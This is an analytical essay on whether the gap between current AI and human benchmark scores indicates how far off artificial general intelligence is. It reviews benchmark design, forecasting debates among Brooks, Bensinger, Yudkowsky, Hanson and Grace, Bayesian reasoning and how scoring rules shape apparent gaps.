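# Does the gap between today's AI and human ability show how far off advanced AI is?

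## What the gap is and what people infer from it

The gap between artificial intelligence (AI) and human ability is the difference between an AI system's score on a task and the score of a stated group of people on the same task. Researchers measure it to compare systems and track progress. Many people also use it to guess when advanced AI will arrive. Advanced AI, which researchers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Some reason that if today's systems do badly compared with humans, AGI must be a long way off. As systems have begun to score well, others have concluded that AGI must be close. Both inferences depend on assumptions about what scores measure, how AI progresses and the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

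### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one. People care about the phenomenon, but the score comes from the task and the metric.

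Suppose a researcher writes 200 questions about railway timetables, such as "you have a bicycle and must reach the coast by noon; which trains can you take?" An AI system gets 80 of them right, or 40%. A hundred adults answer the same questions, and their median score of 85% is the human baseline, so the gap is 45 points. Then ten railway dispatchers take the test and average 97%. Measured against them, the same system has a gap of 57 points. Some years later every leading system scores between 96% and 98%, and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, which researchers call saturation. One of those systems might still be far better than the others at planning harder journeys, but these 200 questions are too easy to measure that difference.

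Many benchmarks lack a human baseline. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 32.4% of the articles compared results with one. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks, most of them for models that handle images, and found a human baseline in 49. Only one of those 49 included a time limit for its human testers, and only one included the screen resolution. So even when a benchmark has a human score, readers often can't tell whether the people and the model took the test under the same conditions.

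*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes what a careful human baseline would need. People and AI systems would get the same instructions, response format and tools. The human sample would be a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Each system would then get a percentile, the share of the sample it outperforms, for each of ten mental faculties such as memory, attention and reasoning.

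The choice of sample matters because, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues, "human-level" has no clear reference point when people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools. Naming the group, as in the railway example, solves this problem for a single benchmark but not for "human-level AI" in general, because nobody has settled which humans the term refers to.

### Advanced AI and dangerous capability

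Definitions of AGI differ enough to shift forecasts of its arrival by decades. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The RAND study also reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116.

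A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm, whether or not the system matches humans at other tasks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gives deception, cyber offence and weapons design as examples. As a rule of thumb, it proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues the wrong ends. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research, and autonomy.

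AGI is measured against human ability, while a dangerous capability is measured by the harm it could cause. One threshold in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is that a system can help an amateur build a biological weapon in a way that meaningfully increases the harm the amateur can do. A system could cross that threshold without outscoring any trained biologist. The threshold depends on how much further an amateur gets with the AI than alone, which researchers can test by giving the AI to some participants and not others.

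Hendrycks and colleagues list "pandemic AI" and "cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI, and note that such systems could arrive before or after it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a narrow ability becomes consequential when it works through a powerful interface or informs a critical decision. It also cautions that a strong score on a reasoning test doesn't establish that a system can plan or carry anything out, so the distinction between dangerous systems and AGI doesn't prove that the dangerous systems will come first.

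### What "far" can mean

Someone who calls advanced AI far off may mean far off in years, and forecasts of when it will arrive vary widely. Sarma and colleagues report central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models based on computing power, compared with 2047 in the survey. Some leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years.

The speaker may instead mean that discoveries are missing. Hendrycks and colleagues name two problems that remain on the way to AGI: systems state falsehoods as fact, and they do not keep learning from experience. The length of such a list doesn't show how long the work will take, because two missing ideas could take a few months or a century to find.

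The gap can also be measured in money or computing power, and a gap that looks large in one unit can be small in another. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses a score of 90% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, as a stand-in for AGI. It estimates that reaching 90% takes about 10²⁵ computing operations in training, and that reaching 95% takes 5.6 times as many. That is a large increase for five points, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a 5.6-fold increase takes about thirteen months (log 5.6 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.07 years). They also estimate that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, which is more than the paper's estimate for either score and a good reason to doubt MMLU-Pro as a stand-in for AGI.

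### The inference from a large gap

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made a typical argument from the limits of current machines to the remoteness of advanced AI in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay on the robotics site Robohub. A Roomba circles over a dirty patch until the sound of the dirt dies down, but it does not distinguish people from other obstacles or know that houses exist. An image-recognition program can find a category that correlates with cats without understanding that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, dexterous hands or other tools, and a deep understanding of people. He thought this would most likely take centuries, and that with spectacular luck, the next thirty years might produce an AI with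 the intentionality of a lizard.

Written out, the inference has these steps. After each comes the kind of evidence that bears on it.

1. Today's system scores far below people. Controlled comparisons bear on this, with the same tasks under the same conditions for both sides.
2. The score measures what the system can do. Here the evidence comes from studies of whether a test captures the ability it is meant to capture, and from retesting one model with better prompts, more tools or more computing time.
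3. The remaining distance closes at a steady rate. The historical record of earlier gaps can support or undermine this.
4. Danger begins only near human level. Tests for particular dangerous capabilities bear on it, and so does observation of systems in use.
5. Systems of today's kind must close the distance. This calls for technical argument about what current designs can learn, and for the history of how often new designs have displaced old ones.
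6. So advanced AI is far off. Surveys and forecasts address this conclusion directly, and past ones have a record to check.

Brooks's essay contains a second argument that doesn't rely on these steps. Brooks pointed out that winged aircraft are more than a century old, yet engineers had only recently got one to land on a branch as a bird does. They did it by working out the mathematics of stalling, and faster computers only helped. This argument rests on discoveries that haven't been made, so it would hold even if the Roomba scored well on every test. It would fail if the discoveries arrived next year, regardless of the Roomba's scores. Brooks also cited a study of 95 past predictions to show that nobody knows when human-level AI will come. In MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, Rob Bensinger replied that this uncertainty is no reason to think it is distant. Hiltzik (2026),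 in *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*, quotes a more recent warning from Brooks that a robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog is far harder to make than most people imagine.

Test scores can understate or overstate what an AI system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having an ability from showing it on a given occasion, so a failed test does not prove the ability absent. Bengio and colleagues write that results depend so heavily on the examples and prompts that testers struggle to establish that a system cannot do something dangerous. They also warn that scores can overstate ability, because developers may have trained a model on the test questions and because systems that do well in the laboratory often do worse in ordinary use. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist interviewed in Scientific American's *In the Race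 to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, said that a person who passes the bar exam can probably do many other things that the exam doesn't test, but a machine with the same score may not be able to. Brooks made a similar argument in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015).

Under the steady-rate assumption, years remaining = (human baseline − system's score) ÷ points gained per year. If the railway system gains 5 points a year, it needs 9 years to reach the ordinary adults and a little over 11 to reach the dispatchers. Hendrycks and colleagues built an "AGI score" from ten abilities worth 10% each, with 100% as AGI. They gave 27% to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 57% to GPT-5, its 2025 successor. That is a gain of 30 points in a little over two years, so the formula gives roughly three more years for the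 remaining 43 points. But both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, and a straight line through two zeros never reaches the human level. The estimate therefore depends on whether one extrapolates the total score or the weakest ability.

People who conclude that AGI is far off usually go on to give advice, which in Brooks's essay was to relax. To justify that advice, they also need the claim that AI becomes dangerous only near human level, which has no bearing on when AGI will arrive. Someone could accept that AGI is fifty years away and still reject the advice, because a system able to run a cyberattack may come much sooner.

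### The mirror inference from a small gap

The opposite argument has the same structure. Its premises are that leading systems score close to people or above them, that the scores measure what the systems can do, that the rest of the gap will close as fast as the earlier parts did, and that systems of today's kind can close it. The conclusion is that advanced AI is near and, on the usual view, so is the danger that comes with it. The first premise is the most vulnerable to saturation, since a small gap on an easy benchmark may only mean that the benchmark has no hard questions left.

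In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks extended this reasoning in a commentary in *Nature*, arguing that by reasonable standards generally intelligent machines already exist. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, summarizes their argument that we judge other people's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and credit them with general intelligence on weaker evidence than we have for current models.

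Philosophers objected in the comments. Tim Maudlin replied that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence, so how a machine produces its answers is relevant evidence rather than prejudice. Daniel Story pointed out that the commentary defines general intelligence by the cognitive tasks humans can do, but then calls it human-centred bias to object that some of those tasks involve a body. Story's objection seems more damaging for anyone trying to predict when advanced AI will arrive, because it means the gap closed partly because the tasks that count changed.

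### The uneven profile of leading systems

Both inferences are hard to draw from the leading systems of late 2026, which far exceed people at some tasks and fall well short at others. Researchers often call such a profile "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) traces the image to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reported that some frontier systems had matched or exceeded human baselines on particular types of task. AI's abilities are also changing quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They listed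 housework among the things AI could not do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) likewise places household robotics among the tasks where humans retain the advantage, and Robohub noted in November that the AI100 report, a periodic study of the field, counts AI that acts through a physical body among the open grand challenges. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* compares human and machine scores on several such tasks but warns that scores are comparable only within a single benchmark, so subtracting a lead in science questions from a deficit in housework gives a number with no clear meaning.

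## The argument that a large gap does not mean a long wait

AGI might be close even if the scores are right and today's best systems fall far short of people at most of the work that matters. Someone can measure that gap carefully and still know almost nothing about how long it will take to close. Writers on AI risk developed this argument in the 2010s, in reply to researchers who thought AGI was very far off. The argument is mostly about what people can justifiably believe about an invention that nobody yet knows how to make, so it also counts against anyone who is sure that AGI is near.

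### Ignorance and distance

In 2015, Rob Bensinger replied to Brooks on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. He started from a tension in the Robohub essay, where Brooks called the time scale for AI "a completely open question" but still put malevolent AI centuries away. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study of 95 predictions that Brooks cited, had noticed the same tension. Sotala thought the study supported the view that human-level AI might come soon or might take a very long time.

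Bensinger compared the situation to heavier-than-air flight. A scientifically literate person in 1850, knowing of many failed machines and predictions, could reasonably doubt that anyone would fly within sixty years, but could not reasonably claim that flight was centuries away. Telling whether it was 50, 100 or 500 years off would have taken a very good model of flight, which nobody had. Bensinger thought that someone would likewise need to understand AGI rather well to be confident that it will arrive nearer to 2500 than to 2100.

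This argument seems right about "centuries", but it is weaker against a modest "not soon". Brooks didn't need a good model of how to build advanced AI to know something about how hard it would be. He pointed to the symbol grounding problem, the difficulty of connecting a machine's internal symbols to the things they stand for, which researchers had known about for decades without making much progress. That slow progress is some evidence of a further wait, even for someone who has no idea how to solve the problem. Bensinger allowed for this too, writing that we might be in the position of someone anticipating the Wright brothers from 1750. A person in 1750 who said powered flight was more than a century away would have been correct.

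Bensinger also did not think AGI was near. He was defending Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had set off the public debate, and Bostrom thought a long wait was more likely than the experts did. In a 2013 survey, the most cited AI researchers gave a median date of 2070 for a 90% chance of AI that could do most human professions. Bostrom thought their estimates put too little probability on later dates.

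Bensinger argued that AGI is worth worrying about even if it is far off, because safe AGI may be harder to build. If AGI is 200 years away and safe AGI is 250 years away, the long wait is no comfort. The computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly argued that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disagrees. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he asks us to imagine people in the year 1000 working on nuclear war or social media addiction. He argues that preparing makes sense only when the time it takes roughly matches the time left. But this objection applies only if we already have good reason to think the wait is long, so it can't be used to show that it is.

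### Why experts see a long road

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known version of the argument in a 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He wrote that heads of AI laboratories typically gave three reasons in popular articles for thinking AGI was decades away: they did not know how to build it with existing technology, they knew from experience how hard it was to get existing systems to do anything impressive, and they spent a lot of time with those systems and saw how stupid they still were. Yudkowsky did not cite the articles, so readers have to trust that his list is fair, though Brooks's essay fits it well enough.

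Yudkowsky replied to researchers who did not know how to build AGI that an invention arrives when the best-informed people in the world work out how to make it, largely regardless of what the average researcher knows. By the autumn of 1942, Enrico Fermi and his colleagues knew how to build a nuclear reactor, but almost no other physicists did. Someone outside the leading project sees a puzzle with more pieces missing than the insiders do. Yudkowsky also argued that to know AGI is decades away, you would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to find, and people rarely know that until the puzzle is nearly complete.

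Sarah Constantin, then working on applications of machine learning, thought this gave too much weight to what might be happening in secret. A hidden lead is always possible, but it should leave traces. When she read papers from the top conferences, she was surprised by how little researchers could do about as often as by how much they could do. If the laboratories had been withholding far better results, their published work should have startled her more often than it disappointed her, unless they were unusually careful about what they released. Her test seems good at ruling out a secret lead of many years, but it would not detect one missing idea that a single group had found six months earlier, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

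If we take the point about peak knowledge at face value, we should also trust the leaders of the top laboratories, some of whom now expect AGI within one to four years. But Bostrom, in a passage that Bensinger quotes, thought AI practitioners had more typically erred by underestimating how hard it is to make a system work robustly in the real world and by overrating their own favourite technique. People at the frontier know more than the rest of us, but their careers also depend on a particular approach succeeding.

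In reply to the point about how difficult the work is, Yudkowsky said that tools improve. He asked people on Twitter to fill in N in the claim that one graduate student can now do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks N years ago. The most common answer was five, but he admitted he didn't know the respondents' credentials, so the figure is only a rough impression. More importantly, companies pay frontier engineers to do things that are only just possible. When those things become easy, the engineers move on to harder ones. Their work therefore feels difficult every year, whether AGI is forty years away or two, so that feeling can't show how far off AGI is.

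This argument has limits, though. Better tools make it easy to repeat past work, but they don't necessarily solve the next problem, as in Brooks's example of the aircraft that lands on a branch.

The simplest form of the inference from the gap is that advanced AI is far off because today's systems are stupid, and Yudkowsky had the least to say about this version. He replied that a researcher who waits for an AI to seem smart in conversation is waiting for AGI itself, and so will get no warning. This reply has not held up well. ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation to many people when OpenAI released it in 2022, but few of them concluded that AGI had arrived. Unless Chen and colleagues are right that AGI is already here, AI systems began to seem less stupid some years before AGI's arrival.

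Yudkowsky suspected that none of the three reasons rested on a forecasting model. When he asked a conference panel to name the least impressive feat that they were sure AI could not manage within two years, most panellists said nothing. He thought anyone who could rule things out for decades should easily have been able to do so for two years.

### Wright, Fermi and Rutherford

Yudkowsky supported his argument with cases in which leading experts misjudged inventions that were close. The historical record supports some of what he wrote about them, but the cases are less clear-cut than he described.

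In a speech in Paris in November 1908, Wilbur Wright said that he had told his brother Orville in 1901, two years before the first powered flight, that flight was fifty years away. The speech appears in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, a collection of aviation forecasts. In another recollection, which Flying magazine dates to a decade after the event, Wilbur gave no number and said only that people would not fly within the brothers' lifetime. Orville remembered the figure as a thousand years, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. An account on a Mississippi State University website says such phrases grow over time, like the fish that get away. These versions are all memories, but in each one Wilbur thought flight was very distant.

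Wilbur's reasoning is more useful here than the number, because he inferred a long wait from a large gap and was wrong by decades, despite being one of the best-informed people in the world about flight. The brothers had just broken the distance record for gliding, and the engineer Octave Chanute had told them that nobody had ever got better results. Yet when they weighed "the progress made and the distance yet to go", they judged their experiments a failure. But Wilbur made the remark at the low point of a bad summer, so it is poor evidence of what he would have forecast after a month's thought. The gloom was brief. The brothers left for home on 22 August, and at the end of the month Chanute invited them to address the Western Society of Engineers. Preparing the speech made Wilbur go back over everything they had learned.

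The case of Fermi is weaker. Yudkowsky wrote that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. The story comes from the physicist Leo Szilard's later recollections. In them, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague pressed him, put the chance at ten per cent. He was estimating a fact about physics, before anyone had established whether splitting a uranium atom releases enough spare neutrons to split others. Within weeks, experiments at Columbia University, some of them Fermi's own, showed that it releases neutrons in useful numbers. This doesn't show that his estimate was bad, because things with a ten per cent chance happen one time in ten. Yudkowsky also recalled that Fermi said a year later that nuclear power was fifty years off, but admitted that he had lost the citation.

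Of these examples, Yudkowsky described Ernest Rutherford's remark of September 1933 least accurately. He wrote that Rutherford had dismissed net energy from atomic fission as "moonshine", but Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did not discover fission until December 1938. Rutherford was talking about the method of the day, firing accelerated particles at atoms. Most of the particles missed, and the process used far more energy than it released. He was right about that method, but he did not foresee a different one using neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's own laboratory the year before. Szilard later said that a newspaper report of the speech set him thinking about a neutron chain reaction. The first reactor ran nine years after the speech. The corrected example is more useful for Bensinger's argument, because Rutherford knew how far one method was from producing power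 but could infer very little from that about how far off nuclear power was.

The obvious objection is that Yudkowsky hand-picked his cases. It would be just as easy to find experts who said "twenty years" about something that still hasn't arrived as experts who said "fifty years" just before a breakthrough. AI has had plenty of these overly optimistic predictions. Bostrom remarks that the expected arrival of human-level machines has moved back by about a year every year since the 1940s.

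Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. He agreed that people also called flight decades away when it really was decades away. But he claimed that people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that not seeing how feels the same two years before a breakthrough as it does fifty years before. Testing that claim would take a full count of such statements, including the ones that came true, and three famous anecdotes aren't enough. They do show that a leading expert's confident long forecast can be badly wrong.

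### A wait that never looks shorter

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay illustrated the problem with a game in which a player rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Each roll has a 5% chance of ending the game, so the expected wait is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 rolls. After thirty rolls without a 1, the expected wait is still 20 more rolls, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones. It is still 20 just before the final roll, when the true wait is one roll. The player knows in advance that the last forecast will be far too high, but can't prevent this because the reasoning behind the forecast contains no error.

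The player can still avoid the worse mistake of assuming that an average wait of 20 rolls means nothing will happen for a while. At every stage of the game, the chance of a 1 within the next five rolls is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Someone who leaves the table for ten rolls will miss the end about 40% of the time.

AI research may not be like this game. If the game instead ended with the hundredth 1, its expected length would be 2,000 rolls, with a standard deviation of about 195, or roughly 10% of the total. In the original game, the standard deviation was 19.5 rolls, almost as large as the expected wait. A player who had collected fifty 1s in the longer game would need at least 50 more rolls and should expect about 1,000. The number of 1s still needed would therefore be a good guide to the remaining time.

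Hanson thinks AI is closer to the long game. He calls the difference "lumpiness", meaning how much of the progress comes in a few big jumps. If all of it came in one jump, with an average wait of two centuries, the chance of AGI next year would be about half a per cent, which he grants would be high enough to justify early work. But he argues that most innovation consists of many small improvements. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. Similarly, the most cited academic papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, and this pattern is much the same in every field.

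Citations measure attention, which is only loosely related to how far a discovery moves a machine toward human ability. The locomotives are better evidence, but even smooth progress can cross an important threshold suddenly, just as a train that gets slightly faster every year will one year become faster than a horse.

In a third version of the game, the player needs many 1s but hasn't been told how many. Yudkowsky believed AI research was like this, and wrote that after the next breakthrough we still won't know how many more we need. Hanson accepts that someone with no idea how many are needed would have to treat the arrival date as close to random. But he thinks we do have an idea, because researchers with long and broad experience can judge how much is left. Their estimates of how far their own fields had come led him to expect a wait of at least a century. In 2019 he said he would be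 very surprised to find such a researcher who thought we were almost there. Some heads of laboratories now expect AGI within a few years, so whatever their motives, experienced researchers no longer look unanimous in thinking it is far off.

Brooks has since offered something closer to the model Bensinger asked for, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026). He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs twenty years or more to spread, and technologies that reshape the economy need over fifty years of large-scale use. These patterns are real, and the ones about deployment are a good reason to doubt that AGI would transform the economy within a year or two of its invention.

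They are less useful for dating the invention itself, because that requires knowing when to start counting. Brooks's main example is the neural network. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, a recognisably modern version followed in 1960, and neural networks overtook other methods of labelling images in 2012. People declared the approach dead many times in between. An observer in 2010 who saw neural networks doing poorly, and allowed ten to twenty years for a new idea to replace them, would have missed that neural networks, by then half a century old, were two years from success.

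### Waiting for an unmistakable sign

Yudkowsky predicted that no clear signal would show when AGI was close, and the title of his essay compares such a signal to a fire alarm. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's interpretation was that people are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps by letting everyone know that everyone else knows it is acceptable to leave. Without such an alarm for AGI, he expected every sign to be open to argument until an actual AGI was running.

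Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, thinks the comparison gets fire alarms wrong. Grace (2021) describes a filmed rerun of the experiment in which an alarm also rings, and the person sitting with actors still stays put. Much of her other evidence on alarms is anecdotal, including a month of tweets from people ignoring them. Her historical cases are stronger evidence. Concern about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA began with a few worried scientists and spread as evidence accumulated. She knows of no single event in either case that settled the matter for everyone.

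Yudkowsky and Grace disagree on a point that matters for timing, which is whether the evidence changes before AGI arrives. Yudkowsky expected people to stay about equally uncertain until very late. Grace expected the evidence and the discussion to keep developing, so that people could choose how early to act. So far each has been partly right. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics in the last few years before AGI pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. He said he had made up the scene to give a concrete example, but AI systems now do both, and forecasts have moved as a result. Yet the signs are still open to argument, as the philosophers' disagreement over whether AGI is already here shows.

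Grace treats the gap as useful information. She argues that the lack of an alarm is no reason to act as though the fire were certain. In her view, people should read the signs they have, allow for their own fear of embarrassment, and build alarms where they want them by choosing measurable benchmarks in advance and agreeing on what to do when a system reaches them. Such an alarm doesn't need to predict the date of AGI, as long as it goes off early enough for the agreed response to help.

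### How much a low score should change a forecast

Reading the signs means deciding how much each one is worth. Constantin's reply to Yudkowsky included the principle that absence of evidence is weak evidence of absence, and probability theory shows how weak or strong it can be. Take some invented numbers. Before seeing any scores, someone gives a 20% chance that AGI is near and an 80% chance that it is far. Suppose leading systems would score badly on a certain test 60% of the time if AGI were near, and 95% of the time if it were far. They score badly. The chance that AGI is near is now

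(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.12 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 14%.

So the low score is evidence that AGI is far, as common sense suggests, but it only lowers the estimated chance that AGI is near from 20% to 14%. The size of the drop depends almost entirely on how often systems would do badly even if AGI were near. Someone who thinks abilities rise gradually and visibly might put that figure at 5% instead of 60%, and then the same score would cut the estimate to about 1%.

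The same calculation applies to a high score, and here Hanson objects to the people who think AGI is near. He says that in earlier booms, in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s, people also pointed to demonstrations of things machines had never done before. If impressive results keep turning up while AGI is far away, they are weak evidence that it is near. The last row of the table therefore uses a 30% chance that systems would score well even if AGI were far away.

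| Assumption | Low score if AGI is near | Low score if AGI is far | Chance AGI is near after a low score | Chance AGI is near after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 95% | 14% | 67% |
| Abilities rise gradually and visibly | 5% | 95% | 1% | 83% |
| Impressive results are common even when AGI is far | 60% | 70% | 18% | 25% |

With Hanson's adjustment, neither result moves the estimate far from its starting point of 20%. His objection therefore weakens inferences from both large and small gaps, at least for tests of this kind.

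Weak evidence can add up. Five independent low scores, each with the original probabilities, would lower the estimate from 20% to about 2.5%. But if systems fail five benchmarks for the same reason, such as an inability to remember anything from one day to the next, the five scores are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. A single discovery that fixed the memory problem could raise all of them.

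Constantin's own reasons for expecting a long wait went beyond low scores. She thought that most progress came from adding computing power, that systems were very poor at applying what they had learned from one problem to another, and that AGI would need new theory. She did not give a date, and admitted that her answers contradicted each other when people pressed her for numbers. She did reject with confidence the narrow claim that AGI would arrive within five to ten years using only ideas already published by 2017. That seems a sensible way to be sceptical, because she specified the prediction she opposed and left open how long the new ideas might take.

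A low score implies a long wait only with a further premise about how systems perform when AGI is near. That premise matters a lot, since changing one number in the example moves the answer from 14% to 1%. Argument alone can't establish which number is right. AGI has no past arrivals to count, so the best substitute is the record of how often machines were still doing badly at a narrower task a few years before they matched people at it.

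## How the choice of score changes the size of the gap

How often machines did badly shortly before they matched people depends on what counts as "badly", which in turn depends on the score. The same answers can place a system near human level under one scoring rule and far below it under another.

### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the answer, as in a long sum. A system that gets each step right with probability p gets the whole task right with probability p²⁰. A skilled person who gets 99% of steps right would get about 82% of tasks right.

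| Steps the system gets right | Tasks it finishes | Gap per step | Gap on finished tasks | Length of task it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 19 points | 81 points | 3 steps |
| 90% | 12% | 9 points | 70 points | 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 4 points | 46 points | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 0 points | 0 points | 69 steps |

Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% closes over half of the gap if we score steps, but only about a seventh of it if we score finished tasks. The last four points per step then close 46 points on finished tasks. Progress near the human level therefore slows down when measured by steps and speeds up when measured by finished tasks, and both calculations are correct. The last column shows the length of task the same system can manage, which roughly doubles each time the error rate halves.

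None of these columns gives the true size of the gap. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that to call a new model a big leap, we need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. No measure of AI ability works this way. Lewis gives the example of a maths test, where someone who scores six out of ten is not 50% better at maths than someone who scores four.

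The table assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. At the opposite extreme, a system might understand the method on 90% of the tasks and misunderstand it on the rest. It would still get 90% of all steps right, but it would finish 90% of the tasks instead of 12%. Real systems seem to lie in between. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at repeated runs by 26 systems. If the runs had been independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. These results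 concern repeated attempts at whole tasks, not steps within one task, but they are evidence against treating every failure as independent.

The table also assumes that the system never corrects a mistake. Suppose it gets 90% of steps right but notices and repairs half of its errors. Its effective rate is then 95%, and it finishes 36% of the tasks. If it repairs nine errors in ten, its effective rate is 99% and it finishes 82%. So it can go from 12% to the human level without making fewer initial mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth in the length of task that AI can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

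Early mistakes can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because models made more errors when their earlier errors were included in the input. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. Per-step accuracy on a short task can therefore overestimate or underestimate per-step accuracy on a long one, depending on how the system handles its own errors.

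### The dispute over emergent abilities

The 20-step calculation is also central to a dispute about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, and collected dozens of examples. In arithmetic, for instance, the smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero, but scores jumped at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If abilities often arrive this way, a score near zero is almost no guide to how far away success is.

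Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule had produced many of the jumps. An exact-match rule gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so the score stays near zero until the model gets nearly every digit right. When they scored the same kind of arithmetic by the number of changes needed to correct the model's answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Finally, they made image models seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough rule.

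Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, and that on some tasks a model's underlying predictions improved while its score stayed at chance. They thought this only partly explained the jumps, because they also found jumps on tasks where the model just had to pick an answer.

In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues found some support for each side. They trained small models many times at each size, changing only the random starting point. On some tasks, the runs split into two groups, one that learned the skill and one that didn't. The share of successful runs rose smoothly as the models grew. Anyone who trained only one model at each size, as companies do with their largest models, could still see a sudden jump, and the jump would be real for that model.

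The mirage argument is convincing about many of the original examples, but it reassures only forecasters, who can use a smoother score to see progress that doesn't show up on a harsher one. The harm can still arrive suddenly, because a hacker's AI that gets 19 of 20 steps right will fail to break in until it gets the last one right too.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's time horizon is meant to express AI ability in a familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It does not measure how long a system can work unattended, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

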